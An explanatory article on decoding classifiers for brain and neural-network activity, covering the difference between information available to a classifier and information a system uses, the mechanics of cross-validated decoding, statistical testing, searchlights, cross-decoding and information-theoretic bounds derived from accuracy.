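# Classifiers That Decode Environmental Categories from Brain States, and Whether the System Uses What They Find

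## The question and the terms it needs

A decoding classifier is a statistical model that uses recorded brain activity to predict which of several conditions held in the outside world. Neuroscientists use these models to find where a brain carries information about faces, places, movements or words, and machine learning researchers apply the same method to artificial neural networks.

Suppose a volunteer lies in a scanner and looks at photographs of faces and houses. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a proxy for nerve cell activity and gives one number for each small block of tissue, or voxel. An experimenter trains a classifier on some of the voxel patterns from one region, each labeled as face or house, and then tests it on patterns it was not trained on. It gets 85% of the pictures right, where guessing would get 50%, and someone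 concludes that the region uses the difference between faces and houses.

Researchers have run experiments much like this one. *Distinct response properties between the FFA to faces and the PPA*, for instance, reports how well a classifier separated face patterns from house patterns in regions of the visual system (FFA is the fusiform face area, and PPA is the parahippocampal place area). The reader's conclusion mistakenly treats three claims as one.

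The claim that the classifier *predicts* is about a program and a set of recordings, and anyone who has both can check it. Information is *available* in a region if the region's activity differs, with some regularity, according to whether a face or a house is in view. The system *uses* that information if the difference in activity changes something later in the brain or in what the volunteer does.

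Prediction is decent evidence of availability, because if the patterns had nothing to do with the pictures, a classifier could beat guessing on new trials only through luck or a flaw in the test. But the experiment gives no comparable support to the claim of use, because it did not track what the region's activity affected. If every fibre leading out of the region had stopped conducting just before the pictures came on, the region's activity would have made no difference to anything the volunteer saw or did. Yet, leaving aside signals that loop back, the patterns would still have differed, and the classifier would have scored about as well.

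Albantakis (2017) makes the same distinction in *A Tale of Two Animats*, an essay on small simulated organisms. She writes, roughly, that better prediction means more information was available to the classifier, but it does not follow that the brain itself is "using" this information. Many researchers have nonetheless taken successful decoding as strong evidence of what a brain region represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the decoder's dictum and reject it in *Decoding the Brain*. The question is what, beyond accurate prediction, would justify concluding that a system uses the information available to the classifier.

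### States, categories and classifiers

Decoding an environmental category from brain states is roughly like looking at an office block at night from across the street and trying to tell from the lit windows whether the people inside have had a working day or a holiday.

A *brain state* is the joint activity of the recorded elements at one time or over one trial, usually written as a list of numbers with one entry per element. The elements may be voxels, single neurons, sensors on the scalp or the units of an artificial network. The list leaves out whatever the instrument misses, so a brain state in this sense is always less than the full state of the brain. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) prefer the phrase "internal state" because it leaves open whether the activity represents anything.

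"Working day" and "holiday" are *environmental categories*, classes of outside conditions that the experimenter chooses and labels and the classifier has to predict. The neighbour could instead have sorted the evenings into wet and dry. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) describes simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Their world could be in 1,600 different states, which the experimenters reduced to four yes-or-no features: whether any of the agent's sensors was active, whether the block was to the left or the right, whether it was small or large, and which way it was moving. The experimenters say that this scheme reflects what they believed to be salient. An agent's network might divide up its world differently, and a classifier trained on the four features would not reveal this.

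A *decoding classifier*, or decoder, is like the neighbour who has kept notes on the windows and the calendar for a month and now guesses the kind of day from the windows alone. If the neighbour gives each window a number of points, adds up the points of the bright ones and guesses "working day" above a certain total, the method is a *linear classifier*, the kind that researchers use most. Researchers usually call the decoder a *probe* when the states come from an artificial network. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) uses that word for any model that learns from labelled examples to relate a system's activations to a set of target features, which researchers define independently of the system. In the example, the labels come from the calendar, and the people in the building may not sort evenings that way.

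### Available information, used information and readout

*Available information* is the statistical dependence between brain state and category that an observer could use, and it exists whether or not anyone does. Claude Shannon's information theory measures it, in bits, by how much learning the state reduces uncertainty about the category. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so if faces and houses are equally common, a brain state that always reveals which one was shown carries exactly one bit. *Reading spike timing without a clock* points out that this quantity is an upper limit on what any decoding algorithm can extract. A particular classifier may extract less.

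The definition is broad because it sets no limit on the observer's skill. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, since the rest of the visual system gets all its information from the eyes through these signals. But extracting that information takes a great deal of further processing. Baker and colleagues compare the case to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for someone who holds the key.

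*Used information* is available information that affects the system's later states or behaviour because of what it indicates about the category. Suppose the office block has a night guard who looks up at the windows and leaves the front door unlocked if enough of them are bright. Whether it is a working day or a holiday then affects the door by way of the windows. If the guard checks a calendar on his desk instead, the neighbour can still learn just as much from the windows, but the guard doesn't use them.

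The "because" in the definition also matters. A letter folded under a short table leg steadies the table and carries information about the sender's summer, but a blank sheet would steady the table just as well. Activity in a brain region can likewise have effects, even large ones, that do not depend on its relation to faces and houses. Showing that a region matters for behaviour therefore does not show that the decoded information matters.

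*Readout* is the way later parts of a system take up and combine the activity of earlier parts. The guard who counts bright windows has one readout; a guard who looks only at the manager's window has another, and doesn't use most of the pattern. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with a thermostat. A temperature gauge sends current down a wire to a heater. In the ordinary design, the heater runs while the current flows and stops when it ceases. But an engineer could build a heater that changes between on and off each time a current passes, or one that responds only to the precise timing of pulses. Someone who measured the current, however accurately, could not tell from the current alone which heater was connected.

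De-Wit and colleagues argue that most brain imaging treats the experimenter as the receiver of the signal, when the receiver that matters is the rest of the brain. They even deny that a signal is information unless it makes a difference to some receiver. That is stricter than Shannon's measure requires, and it leaves no convenient name for what a classifier finds. Distinguishing available information from used information keeps the substance of their point without restricting the word "information".

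Neuroscientists use "decoding" for what an experimenter's classifier does, and many also use it for what one brain area does with the output of another. *Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity*, for example, gives "behavioral readout" and "neural decoding" as two names for the process by which later areas turn neural activity into behaviour. Because one word covers both processes, it is easy to mistake evidence that the experimenter can decode a category for evidence that the brain does. The classifier and the brain can extract very different amounts of information. *MINT*, a software toolbox for measuring information in neural recordings, includes a separate measure of the information that is about both the stimulus and the animal's choice, because little or none of what neurons encode may inform behaviour.

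Baker and colleagues distinguish two properties that information can have between being available and being used. It is *useful* if it is relevant to the system's goals, and it is in a *usable format* if downstream parts of the system could extract it. In their example, a rat is looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls might be well formatted, but it doesn't help the rat find its way, though it would become useful if the rat started climbing out. Object identity at the retina is useful but badly formatted. A state can also be both relevant and easy to read and still have no effect, just as the windows had no effect when the guard consulted his calendar.

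### What representation adds

Reports of decoding experiments often say that a region "represents" faces, rather than that it carries information about them. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* notes that decoding methods have put the notion of representation at the centre of debate, and that neuroscience still lacks a widely accepted account of it. For most purposes, it is enough to define a representation, as Ritchie and colleagues do, as an internal state that carries information and plays its role in the system because of that information.

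Carrying information is only half of that, and that half is very easy to satisfy. Heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Smoke indicates fire, but, as *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) observes, it does not represent fire in any meaningful way. Statistical dependence is also symmetric, so if it were enough for representation, the sunlight would represent the leaves just as much as the leaves represent the sunlight. Marstaller and colleagues give the example of a digital camera, whose chip holds a faithful copy of the scene, although the camera has learned nothing from the picture that will affect what it does later.

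Error is even harder to account for. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where they are. But flipping an image destroys no information, so a classifier trained on the wearer's brain states could in principle learn the flipped arrangement and locate the objects as well as one trained on anyone else's. The error shows up only in the readout, meaning how the rest of the system uses the activity.

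Some researchers use a less demanding notion of representation. In machine learning, people normally call any layer of a network a representation of the input. Baker and colleagues sort existing usage into representations as information, as usable and as used, and decline to rank one above another. The loose sense is fine for comparing the mathematical properties of layers, but it causes problems when a researcher establishes representation in that sense and then draws conclusions that need the strict one, such as that the region helps the volunteer to recognise faces. Evidence of representation in the strict sense has to include evidence of use. Philosophers working on language models have proposed a similar requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding, under which a pattern of activations represents a feature only if the system uses the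 information in the pattern to perform its task.

### Three kinds of system

The question of whether a system uses what a classifier finds applies to living brains, simulated agents and artificial neural networks, but how far an experimenter can investigate it differs a good deal among the three.

Living brains are the case most people care about and the hardest to inspect. De-Wit and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical voxel in the primary visual cortex contains about 40,000 neurons. Electrodes in animals can record single cells, but only a tiny share of them. Interventions are also imprecise. Baker and colleagues note that stimulating or silencing tissue often affects a whole region, even when the hypothesis concerns particular circuits or cells.

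Simulated agents are at the other extreme. They are programs that move about in a toy world under the control of a very small network, whose wiring evolves over thousands of generations as the simulation copies the better performers with random mutations. The agents that Albantakis discusses have at most eight elements, so an experimenter can work out every state and what follows from it, then compare what a classifier finds with a complete account of what the network does. However, agents whose only task is catching blocks may be a poor guide to larger systems.

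Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial neural networks are a good place to find out whether the tools of neuroscience work at all, because researchers can observe and manipulate these networks perfectly. That access doesn't guarantee understanding, since the largest networks have hundreds of billions of adjustable parameters. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the people who study such networks and the people who study brains as facing a joint challenge, with decoding among the tools they share.

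The method was first used on brains. Haxby (2012), in *Multivariate pattern analysis of fMRI*, traces it to a 2001 paper from his own group. That study predicted from activity patterns whether people were looking at faces, houses, chairs or several other kinds of picture (Tong and Pratte, 2012). More sophisticated classifiers followed within a few years. Ivanova and colleagues date the method's use in machine learning to 2016, when several research groups independently began to train classifiers on the internal activations of artificial networks. In 2017 Albantakis presented decoding, by then common in brain imaging, as one way to look for environmental information in evolved agents. By 2026 probes were among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The doubt about whether a system uses the decoded information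 applies to artificial networks too. The same work warns that a network may hold information that no later computation accesses, such as leftovers from earlier processing, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) holds that a high decoding score establishes only that information is available.

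## How the classifier is trained and tested

Decoding experiments follow much the same steps in the same order. Researchers record brain activity, choose which elements to analyse, label the trials, train a classifier on some of them, test it on the rest and average the results to get a percentage.

*Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar, 2026) followed this order to study a set of brain regions that become active in many different demanding tasks. Thirty volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner and pressed one of four buttons, depending on where a shape appeared on the screen. A coloured square showed which of two rules to use for matching positions to buttons. The researchers wanted to know which regions carried information about the position, the rule and the button.

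### From a recording to a score

Blood flow lags nerve cell activity by several seconds, so a scan taken at the moment a picture appears mostly reflects what came before it. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* (Wittkuhn, Krippner and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the scan from about four seconds after the picture appeared. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues instead fitted a model of the expected blood response to all the trials of one kind within a block, and used the fitted strength in each voxel as the pattern. Twelve blocks gave them twelve patterns for each rule, each summarising up to 40 trials.

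Experimenters next choose which voxels to use. A scan of the whole brain has tens of thousands, and most are unrelated to the task. Experimenters usually pick a region by its anatomy or by the results of other experiments, as in this case. Picking the voxels that best separate the categories in the test data would inflate the score.

The labels come from the experiment's log. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues excluded trials on which a volunteer pressed the wrong button, presumably because someone who makes a mistake may not be applying the rule recorded in the log.

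Experimenters test the classifier on patterns they held back from training. Testing it on the training patterns would be worthless, because if there are at least as many voxels as training patterns, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues trained on eleven blocks and tested on the twelfth, then repeated this until every block had been the test block once. This is called cross-validation, and each round is a fold. A volunteer's accuracy is the average over the twelve folds, each of which trains a slightly different classifier.

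### The linear rule with two voxels

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, w·x, where x is the pattern and w is the list of weights. Adding a constant, b, puts the threshold at zero, so a positive result means one class and a negative result means the other.

Suppose a region has only two voxels. In the training trials, faces produce an average response of 3 in the first voxel and 1 in the second, written (3, 1), and houses produce (1, 3). A simple way to get the weights is to subtract the house average from the face average, which gives w = (2, −2). The boundary between the classes should pass through the point halfway between the averages, (2, 2). The weighted sum there is 2 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 0, so b is 0. The boundary is therefore the line x₁ = x₂, and the classifier labels a pattern "face" when the first voxel is more active than the second.

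For a held-out pattern of (2.6, 2.1), the sum is 2 × 2.6 − 2 × 2.1 = 1, which is positive, so the classifier labels it "face". If the volunteer was looking at a house and noise had raised the first voxel's value, this counts as an error. Accuracy ignores how far a pattern lies from the boundary, so a face trial at (6, 0) counts the same as one just on the face side of the boundary.

In this example, the region's average activity is 2 for both faces and houses, so an analysis that compared only the averages would find no difference. Ritchie and colleagues say decoding has a real advantage over older methods because it can detect differences that averages miss, whatever one thinks of the conclusions people draw from decoding results.

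Subtracting the averages works best when the noise in the two voxels is equally large and uncorrelated. Other linear classifiers use the same rule but calculate w and b differently. A linear support vector machine, which Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues used, places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training patterns. Logistic regression, which Wittkuhn and colleagues used, also converts the sum into a probability.

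### Faces, houses and shoes in 2001

The experiment that made decoding popular used an even simpler method. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) showed six volunteers pictures from eight categories: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled nonsense images. Each volunteer completed twelve runs, each with one 24-second block per category. They analyzed voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe whose responses differed between categories.

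The researchers split the data into even and odd runs and computed an average pattern for each category in each half. To tell chairs from shoes, they correlated the chair pattern from the even runs with both the chair pattern and the shoe pattern from the odd runs. If the correlation between the two chair patterns was higher than the correlation between the chair and shoe patterns, they counted the identification as correct. One half of the data therefore served as the training set.

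Accuracy on these pairwise comparisons was 96%, where guessing would give 50%. When a pattern had to match its own category better than all seven others, accuracy was 83%, where guessing would give 12.5%.

Haxby and colleagues tested whether the classifier's accuracy came entirely from the areas that earlier studies had found to respond most strongly to faces or to places. For each pair of categories, they left out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Some signal might still have blurred into neighbouring voxels, so they left those out too, discarding 58% of the voxels on average, and accuracy was still 92%. When they instead used only the voxels that responded most strongly to faces, they identified the categories with 83% accuracy in pairwise comparisons, though accuracy for shoes was not reliably above chance.

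Haxby and colleagues concluded that the representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlapping. Their experiment establishes that information about a category is available well outside the regions that respond most to it, but not that later areas use the weak responses in addition to the strong ones. They acknowledge that their results leave open how brain damage can impair the recognition of faces in particular.

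Researchers have since tested other classifiers on these recordings. *The Decoding Toolbox*, for instance, includes a reanalysis with support vector machines, using one pattern per category per run and leaving out one run at a time.

### Better than guessing

Whether 60% accuracy on two equally common categories is convincingly better than chance depends on the number of test trials. Guessing would get at least 60 out of 100 right about 3% of the time, and at least 12 out of 20 right about 25% of the time. These are one-sided p-values of 0.03 and 0.25, so only the first result counts as better than chance by the usual standard of 0.05. Getting 5,200 out of 10,000 right is very strong evidence that a classifier does better than guessing, but its accuracy is still only 52%.

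The chance level also depends on how many categories there are and how common each one is. It is 50% for two equally common categories and 12.5% for eight. If 70% of the pictures are faces, a classifier that labels every picture "face" scores 70% without using any brain data.

These p-values rest on the assumption that the test trials are independent, like coin tosses. That isn't quite true, partly because the folds share most of their training data. A permutation test avoids the assumption. The experimenter shuffles the labels, repeats all the training and testing, and records the accuracy. Doing this perhaps 1,000 times gives a set of accuracies for labels that have nothing to do with the patterns. The p-value is the share of these accuracies that are at least as high as the accuracy with the real labels, which is usually included in the count.

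The shuffling has to fit the design of the experiment, which sometimes leaves few possible shuffles. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, analysed an experiment with five runs by swapping the two labels in some runs and not in others. There are 32 ways to do this, but swapping the labels in every run only exchanges their names, so only 16 are distinct. The p-value for a single volunteer therefore couldn't be lower than 1/16, or about 0.06, however accurate the classifier was. To get lower p-values, the researchers had to combine shuffles from several volunteers.

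### From volunteers to people in general

Most researchers want to draw conclusions about people in general. They commonly compute an accuracy for each volunteer and use a t-test to check whether the average is above chance, as Haxby and colleagues did in 2001. Allefeld and colleagues argue that this test supports a much weaker conclusion than researchers usually draw from it.

The t-test does work for some measures, such as the difference between a region's response to faces and its response to houses. This difference may be positive in some people and negative in others, so the population average can be zero even though many people's responses differ. If the average is above zero and the differences follow a bell curve, more than half of the population has a positive difference.

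A volunteer's measured accuracy can fall below 50% by chance, but their true accuracy, which an unlimited supply of test trials would reveal, cannot. True accuracy depends on how much information the patterns contain about the category, and that amount can't be negative. The population average can therefore be exactly 50% only if every person's true accuracy is 50%. A significant t-test rules that out, but it shows only that *some* people's patterns carry the information.

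Researchers see only measured accuracies, which fall on both sides of 50%, so Allefeld and colleagues used simulated data to check how the t-test behaves on them. The test was significant more often when the simulated people were less consistent, whereas for ordinary activity differences inconsistency made significance harder to reach. In another simulation, the t-test on accuracies was often significant when only a small minority of people had any effect.

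They propose asking what share of people have the effect. Their method uses the lowest accuracy in the group. Let p be the probability that someone whose patterns carry no information would score at least that high by luck, and let γ be the share of the population whose patterns do carry information. A randomly chosen person scores at least that high with probability at most (1 − γ)p + γ, which is the value if everyone whose patterns carry information is certain to do so. The probability that all N volunteers score at least that high is therefore at most ((1 − γ)p + γ)ᴺ.

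If the lowest score among twelve volunteers is one that guessing reaches half the time, p is 0.5. If at most half of the population had the information, the probability of this result would be at most 0.75¹², or about 0.03, so the experimenter can conclude that most people have it. With six volunteers, the same calculation gives 0.18, which is too high to support that conclusion. At the 0.05 level, even six perfect scores would show only that more than about 61% of people have the information.

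Allefeld and colleagues don't consider this a final solution to the problem, and researchers still test averages. How much that matters depends on how far the average is above chance and how much volunteers vary. Wittkuhn and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of six pictures a volunteer had seen. Using data from the visual cortex, the classifiers were right 63% of the time on average, against a chance level of about 17%. The standard deviation across the 39 volunteers was about 13 percentage points. These results would be hard to explain if only a minority of volunteers had the effect. A minority could more plausibly produce an average of 53% where chance is 50% and many volunteers are at or below it.

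Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues also tested averages, but with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. An advantage of Bayes factors is that they can also provide evidence for chance performance. For information about the button press, the Bayes factor was 130 in the intraparietal sulcus, which is strong evidence that the classifier beat chance, and 0.31 around the anterior insula, which is mild evidence that it did not.

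### Searchlights

An experimenter can try every small neighbourhood in the brain instead of choosing a region in advance. This method is called the searchlight, and the review *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* credits it to Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The experimenter trains and tests a classifier on the voxels within a small sphere, assigns the accuracy to the voxel at the centre, and moves on to the next voxel. The sphere in *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* had a radius of 6 mm and contained 33 voxels. Allefeld and colleagues used a sphere of 257 voxels.

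A searchlight maps where information is available, but less precisely than the map suggests. Asadi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A heuristic information cluster search approach for precise functional brain mapping*, warn that assigning each sphere's score to its centre voxel can mislead researchers about which regions are informative. If each sphere has 257 voxels, each voxel belongs to about 257 spheres, so a single very informative voxel could produce high scores in a ball of voxels around it.

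Searchlights can also miss information. *Multivariate spatial feature selection in fMRI* notes that they ignore how information is distributed beyond each neighbourhood, and that models of larger regions or the whole brain do better for diffuse patterns such as those related to emotions.

Testing so many spheres also produces false positives. If none of 30,000 spheres contains any information, about 1,500 will pass at the 0.05 level. One remedy is to shuffle the labels many times, record the highest accuracy anywhere in the map for each shuffle, and accept a sphere only if its accuracy with the real labels exceeds 95% of those maxima.

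### Testing on new conditions

Ordinary decoding tests a classifier on the same kind of trials it was trained on, while *cross-decoding* tests it on trials that differ in a way the experimenter has chosen. *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing* gives the example of a classifier trained to separate animate from inanimate objects in one set of images and tested on another. If it succeeds, it probably hasn't just learned peculiarities of the first set. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review studies that use cross-decoding to compare patterns between senses, or between perception and movement.

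Haxby and colleagues had already compared responses to photographs with responses to line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. They identified the category correctly in 96% of pairs, even without the voxels that responded most to the two categories being compared. So the patterns were not specific to grey-scale photographs.

Cross-decoding would also be a useful check on the rule experiment. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues used two colours for each rule to prevent a classifier from telling the rules apart by colour. But a classifier might still learn to group red with blue and green with yellow. Training it on one colour from each rule and testing it on the other two would make that much harder.

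Cross-decoding can fail even when the voxels carry the information. In the two-voxel example, suppose that line drawings of faces produce (1, 3) and line drawings of houses produce (3, 1), the reverse of the responses to photographs. A classifier trained on the photographs would get nearly every drawing wrong, but one trained on the drawings would do very well. Allefeld and colleagues point out that such cases are also an exception to the rule that true accuracy cannot fall below chance.

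Cross-decoding is especially useful when the test data have no labels. In *Canonical template tracking*, Palenciano, Senoussi and colleagues (2023) recommend training on a separate task designed to evoke known patterns, and mention dreams and unconstrained imagination as cases where the experimenter cannot know the correct label. Wittkuhn and colleagues also lacked labels for their test data. They trained their classifiers on data from volunteers viewing six animal pictures in random order. Later the pictures followed a hidden statistical pattern, with occasional ten-second pauses when the screen showed only a cross. The classifiers' outputs during the pauses suggested that the visual cortex was replaying the pictures in reverse order.

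There was no picture on the screen during the pauses, so nobody could score these outputs as right or wrong. The 63% accuracy from the first task shows that the classifiers worked on pictures the volunteers were seeing. Applying them to the pauses also assumes that a replayed picture produces a similar pattern to a seen one. The researchers also had to separate replay from the lingering response to the last few pictures, so they modelled that response and, in a second analysis, excluded the affected data.

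### Training at one moment and testing at another

fMRI is too slow to follow what happens within a fraction of a second. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, is fast enough. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues combined their scans with MEG recordings of other volunteers doing the same task, and trained and tested a separate classifier every 5 milliseconds. It could tell which side of the screen the shape was on from 55 milliseconds after it appeared.

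The classifier could barely decode the rule when trials were aligned to the shape's appearance, but when they were aligned to the button press, it could decode the rule from about half a second before the press. People take varying amounts of time to apply a rule, so the relevant activity comes at a different moment after the shape appears in each trial.

Classifiers that work at 100 and 300 milliseconds might rely on the same pattern or on different ones. To find out, an experimenter can train a classifier at each moment and test it at every moment, a method called *temporal generalization*. The result is a square grid of accuracies, with training times along one side and test times along the other. *Action Intentions Reactivate Representations of Task-Relevant Cognitive Cues* describes how to read it. If accuracy is above chance only on the diagonal, where the two times are the same, the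 information passes through a chain of short-lived patterns. If there are also "arms" of high accuracy away from the diagonal, an earlier pattern has probably come back.

A later part of the brain that reads the pattern with fixed weights could get the category at any moment if the pattern is stable, but only when the pattern matches those weights if it changes over time.

Experimenters can change the time and the condition together. In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, researchers trained classifiers on responses to pictures shown at five per second and tested them at every moment of the response to pictures shown at twenty per second, then did the reverse. This let them look for similar patterns of brain activity that arose at different times at the two speeds.

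A failure to generalize is harder to interpret than a success. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* treats it as a sign that the pattern has changed, but only assuming the noise has stayed the same. If the recordings are noisier at 300 milliseconds than at 100, a classifier trained at the earlier time may fail at the later one even though the pattern is identical.

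## What a score says about the information available

An accuracy of 85% means that a classifier guesses the right category 85% of the time. We can use this score to calculate only a minimum for the information available in the brain states, and doing so requires two definitions, a short proof and some arithmetic.

### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about something before any evidence comes in. For a category C whose values have probabilities p(c), it is

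H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

If faces and houses are equally common, each has probability ½, and the entropy is 1 bit. If 70% of the pictures are faces, the entropy drops to 0.88 bits, because "face" is already a fairly good guess. Eight equally common categories, as in the 2001 experiment by Haxby and colleagues, have an entropy of 3 bits.

Seeing the brain state S usually leaves some uncertainty about the category. The average amount left is the *conditional entropy*, H(C|S), and *mutual information* is the amount that has gone:

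I(C; S) = H(C) − H(C|S).

Suppose faces and houses are equally likely, and the brain state is a single neuron that fires on 90% of face trials and 10% of house trials. If it fires, the picture is a face with probability 0.9, and if it stays silent, the picture is a house with probability 0.9. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the neuron carries 0.53 bits. Marstaller and colleagues use these same quantities to build R, their measure of representation in simulated agents, which is the information that internal states carry about the world beyond what the sensors already show.

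An experimenter could in principle find I(C; S) by counting how often each brain state occurs with each category, but in practice there are far too many states. Twenty units that are either on or off have over a million joint states, so hardly any state would occur twice in a few hundred trials. Each state would therefore seem to identify its category perfectly, and the count would give nearly a full bit even if the labels were random. A classifier avoids this problem by reducing the state to a prediction, which has only as many possible values as there are categories.

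### A lower bound from accuracy

The classifier computes its prediction, P, from the brain state alone. The *data processing inequality* then guarantees that

I(C; P) ≤ I(C; S).

The prediction P can't carry more information about the category C than the state S does. P can be worked out from the state and the classifier, so it adds nothing to S, and the two together carry exactly I(C; S). P alone can't carry more than the pair. This argument fails if the prediction has another source, for example if the labels of the test trials leak into the training.

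Above-chance decoding is good evidence that information about a category is available in the brain state. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that if a classifier relies on wrong assumptions about the noise, its accuracy on held-out data suffers. Researchers are then more likely to miss information than to find some that isn't there. In contrast, a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests directly for a difference between the patterns, can produce too many false positives when its assumptions fail.

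If two categories are equally common and a classifier makes errors equally often on both, each prediction is right with probability a, where a is the accuracy. The uncertainty left after a prediction is H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a) bits, so the prediction provides 1 − H(a) bits of information about the category. At 75% accuracy, H(a) is 0.81, so each prediction provides 0.19 bits.

| Accuracy | Information in the prediction |
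|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 85% | 0.39 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

Information rises slowly with accuracy near chance and much faster near 100%. An accuracy of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfection but corresponds to less than a fifth of a bit. Going from 90% to 99% adds about as much information as going from 50% to 85%.

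Adding categories increases both the initial uncertainty and the number of possible errors. Four equally common categories have an entropy of 2 bits. If the classifier is right 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, then after each prediction one category has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. That leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty, so the prediction carries 0.64 bits of information about the category.

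Suppose the four categories are faces, cats, houses and chairs, and the classifier is still right 70% of the time but only ever confuses faces with cats and houses with chairs. The prediction "face" then rules out houses and chairs. The remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits and the prediction carries 1.12 bits, nearly twice as much as if the same number of errors were spread evenly over the other categories. With two categories, a classifier that gets every face and half of the houses right scores 75%. Its predictions carry 0.31 bits, instead of the 0.19 they would carry if the errors were split evenly between faces and houses, because its "house" predictions are always right.

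When the categories are equally common, any given accuracy above chance implies the least information if the errors are spread evenly, a result known as Fano's inequality. The even-error formula therefore gives a minimum for the information even when only the accuracy is known. The full table of which categories the classifier confused with which would often give a higher minimum.

### How far the bound may be from the truth

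A prediction also discards the classifier's confidence. Suppose that on half of the trials the brain state reveals for certain whether the picture is a face or a house, and on the other half it reveals nothing. The state carries half a bit on average. The best possible classifier is right on all of the first half and on 50% of the second, which makes 75%, and the formula gives 0.19 bits. If the classifier also reported which trials it was sure about, its output would carry the whole half bit. (Half a bit is also the most that two equally common categories allow if no classifier can do better than 75%.)

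The recording may lose information too. By the same inequality, the voxels can't carry more information about the category than the nerve cells do, provided the scanner picks up the category only through those cells. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that an accuracy well above chance but well below 100% is therefore ambiguous. The errors may come from noise and gaps in the measurement, or from the activity itself.

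Everything so far assumes that the experimenter knows the classifier's true accuracy, but a score on a limited number of trials is only an estimate of it. If the classifier gets 60 of 100 trials right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%. In bits, that range runs from almost zero to 0.12, about four times the value for 60%.

Mutual information calculated from a table of predictions is also biased upward. It can't be negative, so if a classifier guesses at random, chance irregularities in the table can only push the estimate above zero. With eight equally common categories and 400 test trials, such a classifier would appear to provide about 0.09 bits on average. The experimenter can estimate this bias by shuffling the labels and then subtract it. Without a correction, the "lower bound" could be higher than the true amount.

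### Information that a linear classifier misses

The information in a pattern can differ from the sum of the information in its parts. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example with two voxels. The first responds to the category but is noisy, and the second has no relation to the category but shares some of the first one's noise. The second voxel is useless on its own, but a linear classifier gives it a substantial negative weight because subtracting it cancels noise in the first.

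A linear classifier finds the information in that example but not in the next, which uses a code known as *exclusive-or*. A region has two units. On face trials, both are on or both are off, equally often. On house trials, exactly one is on, and it is equally often the first or the second. Each unit is on half the time for both categories, so neither carries information about the category by itself. Together they carry a full bit, because whether they match determines the category.

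If on is coded as 1 and off as 0, the average pattern is (0.5, 0.5) for both faces and houses. A classifier whose weights are the difference between the two averages therefore has weights of zero and can only guess. Logistic regression also ends up with zero weights if the four patterns are equally common in the training data. A straight line drawn by hand could put three of the four patterns on the correct side and score 75%, but no straight line can put all four on the correct side.

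A nonlinear classifier can distinguish the faces from the houses. If on counts as +1 and off as −1, the product of the two neurons' activities is +1 for every face and −1 for every house. If a later neuron computed this product, a linear classifier trained on that neuron would score 100%, whereas one trained on the earlier two scores at chance. The later neuron would carry no more information about the picture than the earlier two, but the information would be easier to extract.

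### Information for a given kind of decoder

Shannon's measure can't reflect this change because it sets no limit on what the observer can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) instead defines information relative to a family of decoders. Each decoder assigns a probability to every category, and its loss on a trial is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it assigned to the correct category. The information available to the family is the lowest average loss any of its decoders can achieve without the brain state, minus the lowest any can achieve with it.

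For the exclusive-or code, a decoder without access to the state does best by assigning faces and houses probability ½ each, for a loss of 1 bit. The best linear decoder with access to the state does no better, so the region contains 0 bits for linear decoders. Decoders that can multiply reduce the loss to zero, so the region contains 1 bit for them. If the family includes every possible decoder, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information. With a restricted family, processing can increase the amount of information, as the later neuron did.

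De-Wit and colleagues similarly note that in brain imaging, the amount of information potentially available depends on the decoding method. Neuroscientists have mostly chosen linear classifiers. The usual reason, given by Kriegeskorte and Douglas, is that a single neuron that received enough of the pattern could compute the classifier's weighted sum itself. Researchers sometimes call information that a neuron could read this directly "explicit". Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that single neurons may also perform some simple nonlinear operations, so linear classifiers aren't the only ones that could be biologically realistic.

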